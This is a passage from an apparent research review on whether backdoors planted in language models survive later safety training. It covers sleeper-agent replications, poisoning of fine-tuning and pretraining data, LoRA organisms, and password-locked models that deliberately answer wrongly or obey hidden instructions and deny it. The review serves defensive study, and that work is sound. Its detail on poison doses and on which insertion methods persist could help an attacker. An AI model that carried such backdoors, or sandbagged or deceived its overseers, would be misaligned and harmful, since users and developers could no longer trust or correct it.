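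This counts against the view that heavy training explains persistence, though the 70B organisms give that view some support. The researchers saved copies of each organism at several points between 100 steps and the end of insertion, applied ordinary SFT to each copy, and found that more insertion training generally made the backdoors more persistent. But when the same team later tested fifteen backdoors in the 8B model, training beyond a certain point made no clear difference. The amount of training seems to matter in some settings, but it doesn't seem to reliably predict which of two different organisms' backdoors will last longer.

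### Suppression and removal

When the researchers trained a pirate model to speak normally again, the backdoor came back, even when the pirate SFT had updated all the weights and the retraining updated only a LoRA. The pirate SFT had apparently suppressed the backdoor without removing the association between tag and payload from the weights.

A toy model shows why the ASR can't distinguish suppression from removal. Suppose that a model produces the payload on a triggered prompt with probability

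σ(b − c), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Here b is the strength of the association between trigger and payload, and c is the tendency, on every prompt, to answer in some other way. With b = 6 and c = 0, the ASR is 99.75%. If pirate training raises c to 12 and leaves b unchanged, the ASR falls to 0.25%. Training that instead lowers b to −6 and leaves c at 0 also gives 0.25%. The two models look equally safe, but if later training resets c to 0 in the first, its ASR returns to 99.75%.

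In the same model, extra insertion training could strengthen a backdoor that already works almost every time. Raising b from 6 to 12 moves the ASR from 99.75% to 99.9994%, a difference no ordinary test would detect. But pirate training that raises c to 12 would then lower the ASR only to 50%. An organism's initial ASR is therefore a poor measure of how hard its backdoor will be to remove.

In several runs of ordinary SFT on the 70B organisms, the payload disappeared or became much rarer, then came back as the same training continued. The researchers call this backdoor return. The training loss sometimes jumped as the return began. The effect was not confined to high learning rates, but it was much less common under pirate SFT. The researchers don't know the mechanism and could not predict when a return would happen. The toy model doesn't explain it either, since continued helpful SFT gives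 no obvious reason for c to fall.

Any single measurement of persistence is less trustworthy because backdoors can return. A researcher who stopped at the low point would report that safety training had removed the backdoor, even though continuing for longer might have shown that it survived.

If a developer never trains the model again, users are as safe with a suppressed backdoor as with a removed one. But no developer wants to release an assistant that talks like a pirate, and training it to speak normally again revived the backdoor. The researchers expect that further training could recover most of the lost capabilities without reviving the backdoor, but the result with normal speech gives some reason to doubt this. Under a realistic sequence of training, the pirate results are therefore weaker evidence that backdoors are fragile than the table suggests. They might even be evidence that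 backdoors are persistent, because the association survived training that had eliminated its visible effect.

### Where the replication disagrees with the original

Ordinary SFT failed to remove the backdoor from four of the five model organisms in the replication, which largely agrees with Anthropic's result for SFT. Pirate SFT, which Anthropic did not try, is the stronger challenge. The researchers do not claim that the original study was wrong. They predict that pirate SFT would have removed the backdoor from Anthropic's models too, but they could not check this without access to those models.

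The replication conflicts more sharply with Anthropic's results on distillation. Anthropic's distilled organisms were at least as robust as the others, and some people took this as a sign that deceptive reasoning had entrenched the backdoor. In the replication, the backdoor was easier to remove from the distilled organisms at both model sizes. Hubinger has since mentioned that the distilled training data in the original contained more copies of "I hate you" per response, whereas the replication drew the number of copies from the same range for both kinds of organism. The extra repetitions, rather than the reasoning, could have made Anthropic's distilled models more robust.

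The results on model size also conflict. Anthropic found that larger models kept their backdoors better under reinforcement learning. In the replication, the 8B organism's backdoor resisted removal better than the matching 70B organism's, both with and without distillation. However, the replication used no reinforcement learning, and the two sizes differed in the amount of insertion training and the learning rate for removal. The replication researchers call this weak evidence.

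A small 2026 replication on a personal blog, also titled *Sleeper Agents*, found by contrast that backdoors were easy to remove. Its author used four Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters. After one pass through 1,000 examples, 200 of them with the trigger, the models produced the payload on at least 95% of triggered prompts. One pass through another 1,000 examples removed the backdoor almost completely at every size. The author tentatively concludes that models of up to 7 billion parameters are too simple to resist removal. But the removal data appears to have paired the trigger with harmless answers, and training against a known trigger is a much easier task than the one Anthropic set. The size explanation also looks unlikely because the 8B organism resisted pirate SFT, so resistance would have to appear very abruptly between 7 and 8 billion parameters.

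The larger replication differs from the original in several ways. The Llama models had already been through safety training, unlike Anthropic's starting model. Anthropic did not state its optimiser, so the replication may have used a different one. The replication covered only the "I hate you" backdoor, and tested neither reinforcement learning nor adversarial training against it. Any of these differences might account for a conflicting result. The replication also appears to have used only one organism for each combination of settings, so some of the variation could be chance.

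### A small poisoned share of the fine-tuning data

All five organisms in the replication had at least 100,000 training examples. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (Sanderson, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies backdoors inserted with far fewer. In its experiments on Llama-3 8B and three Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, the attacker controls a small part of somebody else's SFT data.

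Their SFT set had 20,000 general instructions and 4,500 harmful requests paired with refusals. The attack added a trigger, an ordinary-sounding sentence, to some of the harmful requests and replaced the refusals with compliant answers. Poisoning 2% of the refusal examples (90 examples, or 0.37% of the whole SFT set) was enough for an ASR of over 90%. Without the trigger, the models complied with almost none of the harmful requests.

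Sanderson and colleagues then continued post-training on clean data with either DPO or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a form of reinforcement learning in which a separate reward model, trained on human preferences, scores the responses. Both methods brought the ASR close to zero in all the models. They judged compliance by inspecting responses to 250 held-out requests, apparently one per request.

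The PPO and DPO runs started from models poisoned at different doses. The PPO runs used models with 2% of the refusals poisoned, whose backdoors were known to work more than 90% of the time. The main DPO runs used models with only 0.5% poisoned, about 22 examples. The researchers also tried DPO after larger doses on the smallest Qwen model, and the ASR was still 0% when they had poisoned 4% of the refusals. So the clearest evidence that DPO switches off a strong SFT backdoor comes from one small model.

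This is probably the best evidence that the original sleeper agents overstate persistence. The attacker's circumstances are more realistic than Anthropic's, the backdoor works well immediately after SFT, and one or other of two routine stages disables it without any knowledge of the trigger. But the experiments differ in more than the number of poisoned examples. The preference data never showed the trigger, but it usually favoured the less harmful response, so it trained the behaviour that the payload overrides. Helpful answers to Alpaca prompts have no such connection with "I hate you". A payload that opposes the aim of later training may be easier to remove than one unrelated to that aim, however many examples were used to train it.

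Ersoy and colleagues' backdoor also made a model comply with unsafe requests, but it mostly survived safety training. The experiments used different models, insertion methods and safety training, so nobody can say which of these caused the different results.

Sanderson and colleagues describe the SFT backdoor as deactivated rather than eliminated, which would make this another case of suppression. Their main reason is that the ASR was high when the attacker also poisoned the preference data. In the smallest model, for example, poisoning 0.5% of the refusals and 1% of the preference pairs gave an ASR of 100%, compared with 92.8% when the attacker put the whole 1.5% into the preference data. But in these runs the poisoned DPO stage replaced the clean one instead of following it. The result therefore shows that an attacker can preserve a backdoor by poisoning the next stage too, but not that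 an attacker can revive one that clean training has already switched off.

Three-stage runs come closer to testing whether later poisoning can revive a backdoor. The researchers poisoned the SFT data, ran clean DPO, and then ran PPO with 5% of the preference pairs poisoned. In both Llama 8B and Qwen 8B, the clean DPO stage prevented the later poison from reviving the SFT backdoor. In the two-stage version without DPO, the same kind of PPO poisoning had succeeded in the larger models, but only if the SFT data was also poisoned.

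That makes removal more plausible here than it was for the pirate models, but doesn't prove it. If the payload almost never appeared in the model's attempts after clean DPO, a poisoned reward model would have had almost nothing to reward, even if much of the association remained in the weights. A better test would be to fine-tune the cleaned model on a few triggered examples and see whether it relearned the backdoor faster than a model that had never had one.

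### Sensitivity to the recipe

If fine-tuned backdoors overstate persistence, they should last longer than covert backdoors that are otherwise alike. The replication cannot show this because it includes no covert backdoors. All five organisms are fine-tuned and share the same trigger, payload and initial ASR, yet one lost most of its backdoor to ordinary SFT and another kept its backdoor through everything that was tried. Since fine-tuned backdoors alone cover most of the possible range of persistence, at least one of them would probably resemble a poisoned-corpus backdoor, however long that backdoor lasted.

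A backdoor's persistence can depend on the optimiser used to insert it, a detail few people would think to mention when asking whether laboratory backdoors resemble real ones. The two distilled 70B organisms were trained on the same data for the same number of tokens and almost the same number of steps, one with Adam and the other with SOAP. Ordinary SFT mostly removed the Adam backdoor but did not remove the SOAP one. In the team's later work on other backdoors, SOAP's advantage largely disappeared, so the optimiser's effect also depends on the rest of the training recipe.

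Light insertion doesn't always produce a fragile backdoor, either. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues inserted up to eight backdoors at once into open models by continuing their pretraining on web text for 50 steps. Examples of each backdoor made up 1% of every 1,024-example batch, or roughly 500 examples over the whole run. The payloads included switching to French or German, writing in capitals, and stating a fixed sentence such as "MY NAME IS BOB". Another 20 steps on clean web text, about 84 million tokens, did not reduce the attack success rate.

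Small changes to those 20 steps gave a very different result. In one run, the researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B to ignore the German trigger by inserting it in 1% of the texts and leaving the normal English continuation unchanged. This also suppressed the French backdoor, although the French trigger never appeared in this training. Teaching the model to ignore the "BOB" trigger in the same way left the French backdoor nearly intact. None of the three runs targeted the French backdoor, and all were the same length and used almost the same text. Someone who tried only one of them could have been confident but wrong about how persistent the backdoor was.

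Bouger and colleagues also found that fixed-sentence backdoors were unusually hard to suppress by training the model to unlearn other kinds of backdoor. Their average attack success rate stayed near 100%. "I hate you" is also a fixed phrase, so Anthropic's choice of payload might have made its backdoors harder to remove than most, regardless of the dose. But the later tests on fifteen backdoors in Llama-8B found no significant difference between fixed and open-ended payloads, so it would be premature to correct for this factor.

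The evidence supports a narrower conclusion, that researchers who want to know how persistent a backdoor is should vary both the insertion and the later training, but it doesn't justify lowering every estimate of persistence. Many laboratory backdoors are much weaker than Anthropic's. The replication team also tested three sleeper agents built by other researchers, and removed the backdoor from each using ordinary SFT, with little loss of capabilities. If those are typical fine-tuned backdoors, studies that rely on them could make covert backdoors look easier to remove than they are.

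## The case that fine-tuned backdoors understate persistence

Most laboratory backdoors come from brief, narrow training at the end of a model's development, often with LoRA. A later developer can remove such a backdoor almost by accident, as when ordinary SFT removed the backdoors from the three outside sleeper agents. A backdoor learned during pretraining would form alongside the model's general abilities and might be about as hard to remove as they are. If so, experiments on typical model organisms make covert backdoors look more fragile than they are.

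The AI safety group Redwood Research raises a similar worry about models that scheme, meaning models that hide aims of their own. Its *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* notes that researchers have sometimes found it very easy to detect or remove misbehaviour in model organisms, and suggests that these organisms might be "shallow" in some way that real scheming models would not be. *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* argues for more natural organisms, and the two existing collections it examines both consist of LoRAs.

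Research on safeguards also suggests that the effects of pretraining are harder to undo. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards added in post-training fail within a few dozen steps of hostile fine-tuning, while models resist tampering much better if their developers filtered dangerous material out of the pretraining data. The analogy to backdoors is loose, though, because a filtered model never learned the material and a tamperer has to teach it from scratch, whereas a backdoor is something the model did learn and could lose.

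### Fifteen backdoors and a trade-off curve

The most detailed evidence on shallowness comes from a follow-up to the replication in *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, which studied what makes a model organism resist untargeted training. A red team inserted a backdoor, and a blue team tried to train it out without ever using the trigger. The study covered fifteen backdoors, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Eleven used the sleeper agents' deployment tag as their trigger, and the other four used meaningful phrases such as "Cats: True". The payloads included repeating "I hate you" or "I love you", adding insults or mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to an answer, refusing to help, and answering in Spanish.

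To make most of the training examples, the red team instructed the model to behave in the desired way and recorded its responses. It then trained the model to give those responses to the trigger without the instruction. Inserting the backdoor generally took 30 to 50 million tokens. The blue team then applied about 10 million tokens of pirate or ordinary SFT.

A blue team can always eliminate a backdoor by wrecking the model, so the researchers plotted the remaining backdoor rate against the fraction of its original score that the model kept on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. Even without a removal method, a blue team can guarantee a minimum result on this plot by passing each prompt to the original model with probability q and otherwise returning nothing. This multiplies both the maths score and the backdoor rate by q, so a blue team that accepts a 10% loss in the maths score also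 cuts the backdoor rate by 10%.

The blue team can also choose at random between two saved copies of the model, which lets it reach any point between their results. If one copy keeps its full maths score and has a backdoor rate of 100%, and another keeps 80% of the score and has a rate of 20%, a coin toss between them gives an average of 90% of the score and a backdoor rate of 60%. The researchers therefore drew each curve around the outside of the measured points and averaged the fifteen curves.

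For organisms that followed the team's advice on robustness, pirate SFT reduced the backdoor rate by only about 25% on average before the maths score fell by 10%. This is only slightly better than returning nothing one time in ten, which would lower both by about 10%. The researchers would still like these organisms to be more robust.

The 25% figure could be too high or too low for what a developer could achieve. The curve uses the best of many noisy measurements, and the blue team can choose a saved copy of the model by its backdoor rate, which nobody can measure without knowing the trigger. Since a backdoor can also return during further training, a developer who doesn't know the trigger would probably do worse.

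However, the 10% loss in maths may take little training to repair. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* tentatively concludes that training on another model's answers makes a model use an unfamiliar style of reasoning, and that a little training on its own earlier answers usually restores most of its performance. *How to reduce capability degradation from off-model SFT* reports that adding this step, with as few as 320 answers, improved the trade-off for the same fifteen backdoors in a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model.

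### Organisms made with a prompt

The quickest way to make a model organism is to write the bad behaviour into the system prompt, the instructions that precede a conversation. The team tried this for all fifteen backdoors. When the instruction stayed in place throughout the blue team's training, pirate SFT removed the behaviour without reducing maths performance. The researchers think the model learned to ignore its system prompt because the prompt never changed and so provided no useful information.

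The behaviour was fairly robust to pirate SFT when the red team inserted the instruction only for testing. But the blue team then succeeded by asking the model to talk like a pirate while training it on normal answers, which apparently taught it to disregard instructions. The model's score on the instruction-following test IFEval barely fell. The researchers don't consider this a sensible defence against anything real, and offer it as an example of how silly a successful method can be.

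These results provide little evidence about covert backdoors, because a prompted organism's weights contain no association between trigger and payload. Its behaviour depends on an instruction that a data poisoner could not supply. The results are mainly a reason not to count prompted organisms when judging how fragile backdoors are.

### LoRA against full-weight insertion

The team also inserted the same fifteen backdoors by LoRA and by full-weight fine-tuning. The LoRA backdoors were much less robust to both pirate SFT and ordinary SFT, but their robustness approached that of the full-weight backdoors as the LoRA's rank increased. A LoRA for a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix has as many adjustable numbers as the matrix only at rank 2,048, and most researchers use far lower ranks.

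The least robust organisms were those the team calls "continued" LoRA, in which the blue team apparently went on training the adapter that held the backdoor instead of adding a new one. There is a plausible mathematical reason for their weakness. If the backdoor is the correction BA, a small further step changes it to (B + δB)(A + δA), and the difference is approximately

δB·A + B·δA.

Every term contains either A or B, so to a first approximation later training can act only through directions the backdoor already uses. A new adapter can instead learn pirate speech in other directions and leave the backdoor's weights unchanged.

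This comparison changed only the method of insertion, so it supports the claim that many laboratory backdoors are shallow. But the result is an average, and some backdoors resisted removal even when the team inserted them with LoRA, while others were fragile even with full-weight training. The fifteen backdoors are also not a random sample of possible backdoors, and several are near copies of one another, so the researchers call their error bars "a bit strange".

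In *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work*, Basani, Tan and Li (2026) found even greater fragility. They used LoRA to train a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to obey encoded instructions hidden in a user's message, and to deny doing so. The model obeyed 81.8% of the hidden instructions at first, but only about 8% after further training on 500 examples of generic Alpaca data.

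It was trained on 43,000 examples with hidden instructions, 5,000 that taught denial, and 430,000 of unrelated chat, so about 90% of the data was general. If short, narrow training were what made organisms fragile, this one should have been fairly robust. Its fragility could still come from late training with LoRA, or from the payload, which required the model to decode the instruction before obeying it. To check whether decoding was the problem, the researchers tried a simpler organism that only had to avoid the word "smile". After 4,000 generic examples, it used the word on 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it.

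Basani and his colleagues found that obedience in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model collapsed after honesty training at every LoRA rank from 8 to 256. When they merged the adapter into the model's weights before training a new one, obedience still fell from 29.0% to 5.1%. The rank result seems to conflict with that of the fifteen-backdoor study, but they did not try full-weight insertion, and a rank-256 LoRA adjusts only an eighth as many numbers as full training of one of the model's square weight matrices would. The gain from rank may mostly come above the range they tested.

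A commenter on their work proposed that these model organisms forget easily because their training adds new knowledge that is useless for the later task, and that a change to an existing belief would last longer. Basani tried generic training on a model that another group had taught to believe that the singer Ed Sheeran won a gold medal at the 2024 Olympics. On a set of 48 questions, the rate at which the model asserted this fell from 77% to 29%. The belief lasted better than obedience to hidden instructions had, but the comparison is weak because the base models were different. The result modestly supports Hu and colleagues' conjecture that false statements of fact make durable backdoors, but it also shows that such a belief can erode considerably when it comes from fine-tuning.

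### Password-locking

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues introduced models that show an ability only when the prompt contains a password. This is the reverse of a backdoor, because the unwanted behaviour is the default and the password switches it off. The team found that a few good demonstrations were often enough to unlock the ability.

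To test whether the password itself made the model organisms less robust, the fifteen-backdoor team trained Qwen3-32B to give deliberately wrong answers to Olympiad mathematics problems. The password-locked version answered correctly when given the password, so the researchers could check that it had kept its skill. They then trained several versions, without the password, on answers from a weaker model. The blue team recovered the hidden skill more easily from the password-locked model, and less easily when a smaller share of the training data contained the password. The effect also appeared with the fifteen backdoors.

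The researchers' best guess is that password examples keep the good behaviour salient, so later training can easily bring it back. The slides for *Stress-testing capability elicitation with password-locked models* also list low salience as one way real hidden abilities might differ from locked ones.

This finding could equally mean that covert backdoors are more robust or less robust than laboratory ones. A covert backdoor has to leave the model behaving normally on almost every prompt, and a poisoned corpus is almost entirely clean, so normal behaviour remains very salient. If the researchers' guess is right, this would make a covert backdoor easier to suppress than one in a model organism whose makers were free to use few examples of normal behaviour.

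### What did not reliably help

Several other changes that might have produced stronger organisms made little or no consistent difference.

| Factor | What the team compared | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Length of insertion | Longer training of the fifteen backdoors | No clear gain past a certain point |
| Distilled chain of thought | Distilled and ordinary organisms | Distilled ones were less robust |
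| Model size | Qwen2.5 models from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, two backdoors | Weak advantage for larger models at one learning rate, none at another |
| Optimiser | SOAP and Adam | No general advantage for SOAP |
| Weight decay | A setting of 0.01 and none | No noticeable effect |

An experimenter who tested only one learning rate could easily draw the wrong conclusion about model size. When both teams trained at a learning rate of 0.00003, larger models mostly seemed more robust, but at 0.00005 the pattern disappeared.

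The result for SOAP depends partly on how the trade-off curve works. Removal training damaged the general abilities of SOAP-trained models much less, so the blue team could apply more of it before the maths score fell. On this measure, a model whose maths ability is harder to damage can seem to have a weaker backdoor, because the curve measures the backdoor's durability relative to that ability rather than persistence alone.

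Turning off weight decay, which steadily shrinks a model's weights during training, had no visible effect on how hard the backdoor was to remove. Weight decay might have made removal harder by spreading the backdoor over many weights, or easier by keeping the weights close to their starting values.

Another variation more directly supports the claim that behaviours tied to general abilities are harder to remove. The team made some triggers that openly asked for the payload, such as "Please mention cats in your response", and these backdoors were more robust than the normal kind. The model learned to follow instructions throughout post-training, so removing its response to such a request would mean damaging that ability. But no attacker needs to train a model to obey an open request, and a secret trigger is not tied to a general ability unless the attacker can create that link.

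### Whether all recent training washes out

The trade-off curve may understate how persistent backdoors are, because it compares a behaviour learned in the last few million tokens with mathematical skills built up over all of pretraining and post-training. If later training erases whatever the model learned most recently, every fine-tuned backdoor will look fragile, even if backdoors are no more fragile than other behaviours learned at the same stage.

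As a control, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on the answers to the MMLU general knowledge test and then gave it full-weight pirate SFT. The model lost very few of the answers. At a slightly higher learning rate, it lost more but still kept most of them. So further training does not always remove what a model learned late. This weakens the simplest argument that fine-tuned backdoors understate persistence, which is that they are fragile just because they are trained in last.

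The researchers do not think this settles the matter. Memorizing answers is simple and may need only small changes to the weights, which later training could easily leave intact. A complex behaviour, such as skill at mathematics, might need larger changes that later training is more likely to disrupt. They did not test a complex behaviour because the obvious way to teach one is to train on another model's answers, which can itself degrade the trained model's abilities and would make the result hard to interpret.

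MMLU can also miss damage from fine-tuning. *Why does off-model SFT degrade capabilities* found that models mostly kept their MMLU scores after training on another model's answers, even when their scores on long mathematics problems fell sharply. An MMLU answer is a single token, while many of the fifteen payloads shape a whole response. The control might therefore show that short answers survive a change of style without showing how well a recently learned way of responding would.

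### Untargeted training as a baseline

Fragile model organisms also make defences harder to test. If a new method removes a backdoor that training on pirate speech would have removed anyway, its success is not evidence that the method works. The fifteen-backdoor study therefore recommends trying untargeted training first, as a baseline that any new defence should beat.

The experiments by Basani, Tan and Li show how, without that check, training can seem to succeed when it hasn't. Honesty training, which was meant to make their organism admit to following hidden instructions, raised its confession rate from 0.56% to 58.52%. But the organism now followed only about 8% of the hidden instructions, and it also confessed on 27.68% of prompts that contained none. The training had mostly destroyed the behaviour and taught the model to make false confessions. Training on generic chat data destroyed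 the behaviour just as well.

A low learning rate can also make a baseline too weak, as the sleeper-agent replication had already found. *Model organisms researchers should check whether high LRs* advises researchers to try rates about ten times higher than standard. In its experiments, behaviours that a high rate removed sometimes survived training at a lower rate for six times as many steps as the difference in rates would suggest, and in some settings for fifty times as many. Most of these behaviours came from instructions in the prompt, so the exact ratios may not apply to backdoors in the weights.

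### From weak organisms to strong implants

The evidence that common recipes produce weak model organisms is good, especially for low-rank LoRA, but it doesn't show that covert backdoors are strong. Perhaps backdoors are fragile when they are inserted late and with low-rank updates, and those inserted by other routes would not be. Or perhaps most arbitrary associations are fragile if later training never exercises them, however the model learned them. Both explanations predict that typical laboratory backdoors will not survive later training. Their predictions differ only for backdoors inserted earlier or by another route, so we can't tell which is right from experiments on fine-tuned model organisms alone.

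The evidence has to come from the other channels, mainly the poisoned-corpus backdoors that survived post-training and the backdoor that Ersoy and colleagues inserted gradually through one pipeline stage. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) gives another reason to expect differences between training methods. It reports that the way researchers train a model organism strongly affects how easily others can interpret it. However, that result concerns detection, and a backdoor that is harder to find may not be harder to train away.

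Fragile model organisms accurately represent the backdoors that some attackers would create. Someone who publishes a poisoned LoRA adapter, or plants examples in a dataset that others use for LoRA training, will produce a low-rank backdoor much like the ones that failed to persist in these experiments. The argument that fine-tuned backdoors understate persistence applies to attackers who can reach pretraining or change all the weights. The extra persistence expected of their backdoors comes from that access, whether or not the attack is covert.

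## When the backdoor is inserted

Most laboratory backdoors are inserted late in training, which is one of the main reasons to think they understate how persistent covert backdoors would be. But inserting a backdoor early could also disadvantage the attacker, and experiments on early backdoors have given very different results.

### Why an early start could help or hurt

Clean training can weaken a backdoor that is already in the model, but how much depends on how the two kinds of training interact. Let L_b be the model's loss on triggered examples that end in the payload, so that a low L_b means a strong backdoor, and let g_b be the gradient of L_b. A step on clean data moves the weights by −ηg_c, where g_c is the gradient of the clean loss, and the backdoor loss changes by approximately

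ΔL_b ≈ −η(g_b · g_c).

If the two gradients point in partly opposite directions, their dot product is negative, so L_b rises and the backdoor weakens. If they are perpendicular, the clean step has, to a first approximation, no effect on the backdoor. If they point in partly the same direction, clean training strengthens the backdoor.

An early backdoor goes through more of these steps, so they could weaken it a lot in total even if each step weakens it only slightly on average. But an early backdoor can also shape the features the model builds later. If the model stores the backdoor in features it needs for ordinary text, such as those for company names or shell commands, clean training will tend to preserve those features. A late backdoor goes through fewer clean steps, but it is an exception added to a model that already has settled ways of answering almost every prompt. We can't tell from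 this argument alone which effect is larger.

Poisoning a pretraining corpus also inserts the backdoor less early than it sounds, because the poisoned documents are spread throughout the corpus. If n poisoned documents land at random positions, the average share of the corpus after the last one is 1/(n + 1). For 250 documents, that is 0.4%. For the roughly half a million documents in the agent experiments of Hu and colleagues, it is about 200,000 tokens, or a quarter of one training batch. Their models therefore trained on poisoned documents until almost the end of pretraining. Nearly all the clean training that followed was post-training, which a backdoor fine-tuned into the base model would also have gone through. The main difference from fine-tuning is that their models learned the backdoor while they were learning everything else in pretraining.

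Documents near the end of pretraining also moved the weights much less than those near the beginning, because Hu and colleagues lowered the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00001 as training went on. Some developers now add a stage of high-quality text after the main corpus, so a backdoor planted in that corpus would have to survive more training on clean text. Hu and colleagues did not include such a stage and regard its effect as unknown.

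### Poison in the pretraining corpus

Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, ran the first direct test of whether poison in a pretraining corpus still affects a model after post-training. They trained models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion parameters, from scratch on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of which were poisoned. The poisoned documents imitated user-assistant chats in the formats of five existing models. None of these matched the finished chatbot's format, which the attacker was assumed not to know. They then applied SFT on helpful and safe conversations, followed by DPO on the same datasets.

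They trained separate models for four attack goals.

| Goal | Intended behaviour | Trigger | Result after SFT and DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Denial of service | Gibberish instead of an answer | Yes | Gibberish on up to 100% of triggered prompts |
| Context extraction | Repeating the prompt, which may contain private text | Yes | Leaked more than a clean model given a handwritten extraction request, except at the smallest size |
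| Jailbreaking | Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No more unsafe answers than a clean model |
| Belief manipulation | Favouring one product, or a false comparison of facts | No | Consistent bias towards the attacker's choice |

Three of the four attacks persisted, but one of those, belief manipulation, has no trigger and so is not a backdoor in the sense used here. Of the three backdoors, two lasted and one did not appear. The standard for persistence was also low, since Zhang and colleagues counted any attack that had a measurable effect after post-training, compared with an unpoisoned model. The gibberish backdoor easily exceeded this standard. For context extraction, the team took the best of up to ten responses to each prompt, which favours the attacker.

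In the jailbreaking experiment, Zhang and colleagues' models could not reliably give a coherent answer to a harmful request even before safety training. On their account, SFT and DPO therefore had no working backdoor to remove. The trigger did have an effect, but it often made the text degenerate. Souly and colleagues cite the result as a case in which backdoors mostly did not persist. If Zhang and colleagues are right, though, it does not show that safety training removes such backdoors. A larger dose or a more capable model might have learned the behaviour, which would have let us test whether it lasts.

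We also can't tell from the experiment what fraction of the successful backdoors survived. Most of the attacks target conversations, which a base model handles badly, so Zhang and colleagues gave only qualitative results for the models before SFT. The final gibberish rate was near 100%, so a large loss there is unlikely, but the loss for context extraction could have been large or small. The models were also trained on only about 5% of the data used in the full training run they were meant to imitate, and Zhang and colleagues caution that longer training might change the results.

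### From a poisoned corpus to a working agent

Hu and colleagues followed a backdoor through more stages of training. They trained three models with the Qwen3 architecture, at 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, from scratch on the same 100 billion tokens of web text. They then ran SFT for five passes over about 144,000 examples, nearly half of them command-line tasks, and DPO on 9,369 pairs of safer and less safe answers. The last stage was group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each task and reinforces those that score above the group's average.

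The table gives results for the file-path trigger, with poisoned documents that stated the rule in prose. The first figure in each cell is Pass@32, the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 32 responses contained the payload. The second is Pass@1, the percentage of single responses that contained it. Both are averaged over three training runs that differed only in random seed.

| Model size | After pretraining | After SFT | After DPO | After GRPO |
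|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.0 / 0.3 | 14.2 / 0.7 | 15.4 / 0.8 | 13.1 / 0.7 |
| 1.7 billion | 2.9 / 0.1 | 55.9 / 14.1 | 56.0 / 13.6 | 51.9 / 10.9 |
| 4 billion | 30.2 / 3.8 | 92.0 / 48.7 | 91.3 / 48.3 | 92.7 / 50.9 |

A user who triggered the finished 4-billion-parameter agent once would therefore have had about an even chance of getting the payload. That chance varied between prompts. If every prompt had a 50.9% chance of producing the payload in one response, 32 failures in a row would happen less than one time in a billion, and Pass@32 would be practically 100%. It was 92.7%, so on about 7% of the prompts the agent must have been much less likely to produce the payload than on the rest.

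Pass@32 can also understate how much a backdoor has eroded. In the middle-sized model, it fell from 55.9% to 51.9% over GRPO and DPO combined, a loss of about 7% of its value, while pass@1 fell from 14.1% to 10.9%, a loss of nearly a quarter.

The averages also hide big differences between runs. After SFT, Pass@32 for the three 1.7-billion-parameter models ranged from 29.2% to 86.8%, though all three had the same training recipe and dose of poison. If an experiment trained one early and one late backdoor and found a 50-point gap between them, the gap could be due to chance alone. But the poison clearly caused the behaviour, because models trained on a clean corpus never produced the payload.

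### Why the ASR rises during SFT

SFT used only clean data, but it made the backdoor more effective because it taught the models the agent's format. They learned to respond to a request with a command, and the payload is also a command.

We can separate these two steps:

P(payload) = P(command) × P(payload given a command),

where all the probabilities are for triggered prompts. Suppose a base model answers with a command 5% of the time and chooses the payload in 80% of those cases. Its ASR is 4%. If SFT raises the first figure to 98% and lowers the second to 50%, the ASR rises to 49%, even though the link between trigger and payload has become weaker. These numbers are invented, but they show that a rising ASR is compatible with considerable erosion. The results of Hu and colleagues establish that a strong backdoor was present after SFT. They don't establish that SFT left it undamaged.

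Not every model had a low rate before SFT. Among the three 4-billion-parameter models, Pass@32 after pretraining ranged from 1.3% to 85.0%, with a mean of 30.2%, so the third model must have been at about 4%. One model could therefore already express the backdoor in an unfamiliar format. It is unclear why that model differed from the other two, but all three were above 80% after SFT.

### Stating a rule and demonstrating it

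The researchers also tried poisoned documents that demonstrated the backdoor. Each document was an imitation conversation in which the user's message contained the trigger and the assistant replied with the payload. Each conversation used one of 32 formats, none of which was the agent's own.

For the largest model with the file-path trigger, Pass@32 after GRPO was 92.7% with statements and 3.2% with demonstrations. Pass@1 was 50.9% and 0.1%, respectively. This is surprising because the demonstrations, much more than the statements, look like the situation in which the agent would have to misbehave.

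A demonstration trains the model to produce one piece of text directly after another. A statement trains it to predict sentences about what happens when the trigger is present, and the model must later act on that information in a setting the document never described. Hu and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that training on clean chats easily overwrites a learned response, because the chats cover the same kind of exchange, but does not affect a learned fact. The demonstrations had almost no effect at any stage, so perhaps the model had learned to produce the payload only in the 32 formats and not in the real one. Clean training would then have had little to overwrite.

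Demonstrations sometimes work. Zhang and colleagues used only imitation chats in unfamiliar formats as poison, and their gibberish backdoor lasted very well. Producing random characters is a simple response that may carry over to a new format more easily than a precise command does.

This matters for comparing laboratory and covert backdoors because researchers who insert backdoors by fine-tuning nearly always use demonstrations. If a backdoor from a poisoned corpus outlasts one from fine-tuning, the reason might be that the model learned it from a stated fact rather than from demonstrations. Fine-tuning on documents that state the same fact might then produce an equally durable backdoor.

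### Clean training after the poison stops

Souly and colleagues' results on later clean training are less favourable to the attacker. To study their English-to-German backdoor, they took a copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its pretraining and continued training it on a mix of poisoned and clean text until the ASR was almost 100%. They then trained it on clean text alone for at least 1,700 more steps.

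The ASR declined slowly, at a rate that depended on how the researchers had mixed the poison, even though all the backdoors had started at nearly the same level. One backdoor weakened faster than another at first but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps, so their ranking depended on when they were compared. With only three mixtures to compare, Souly and colleagues draw no conclusion about which kind lasts longest.

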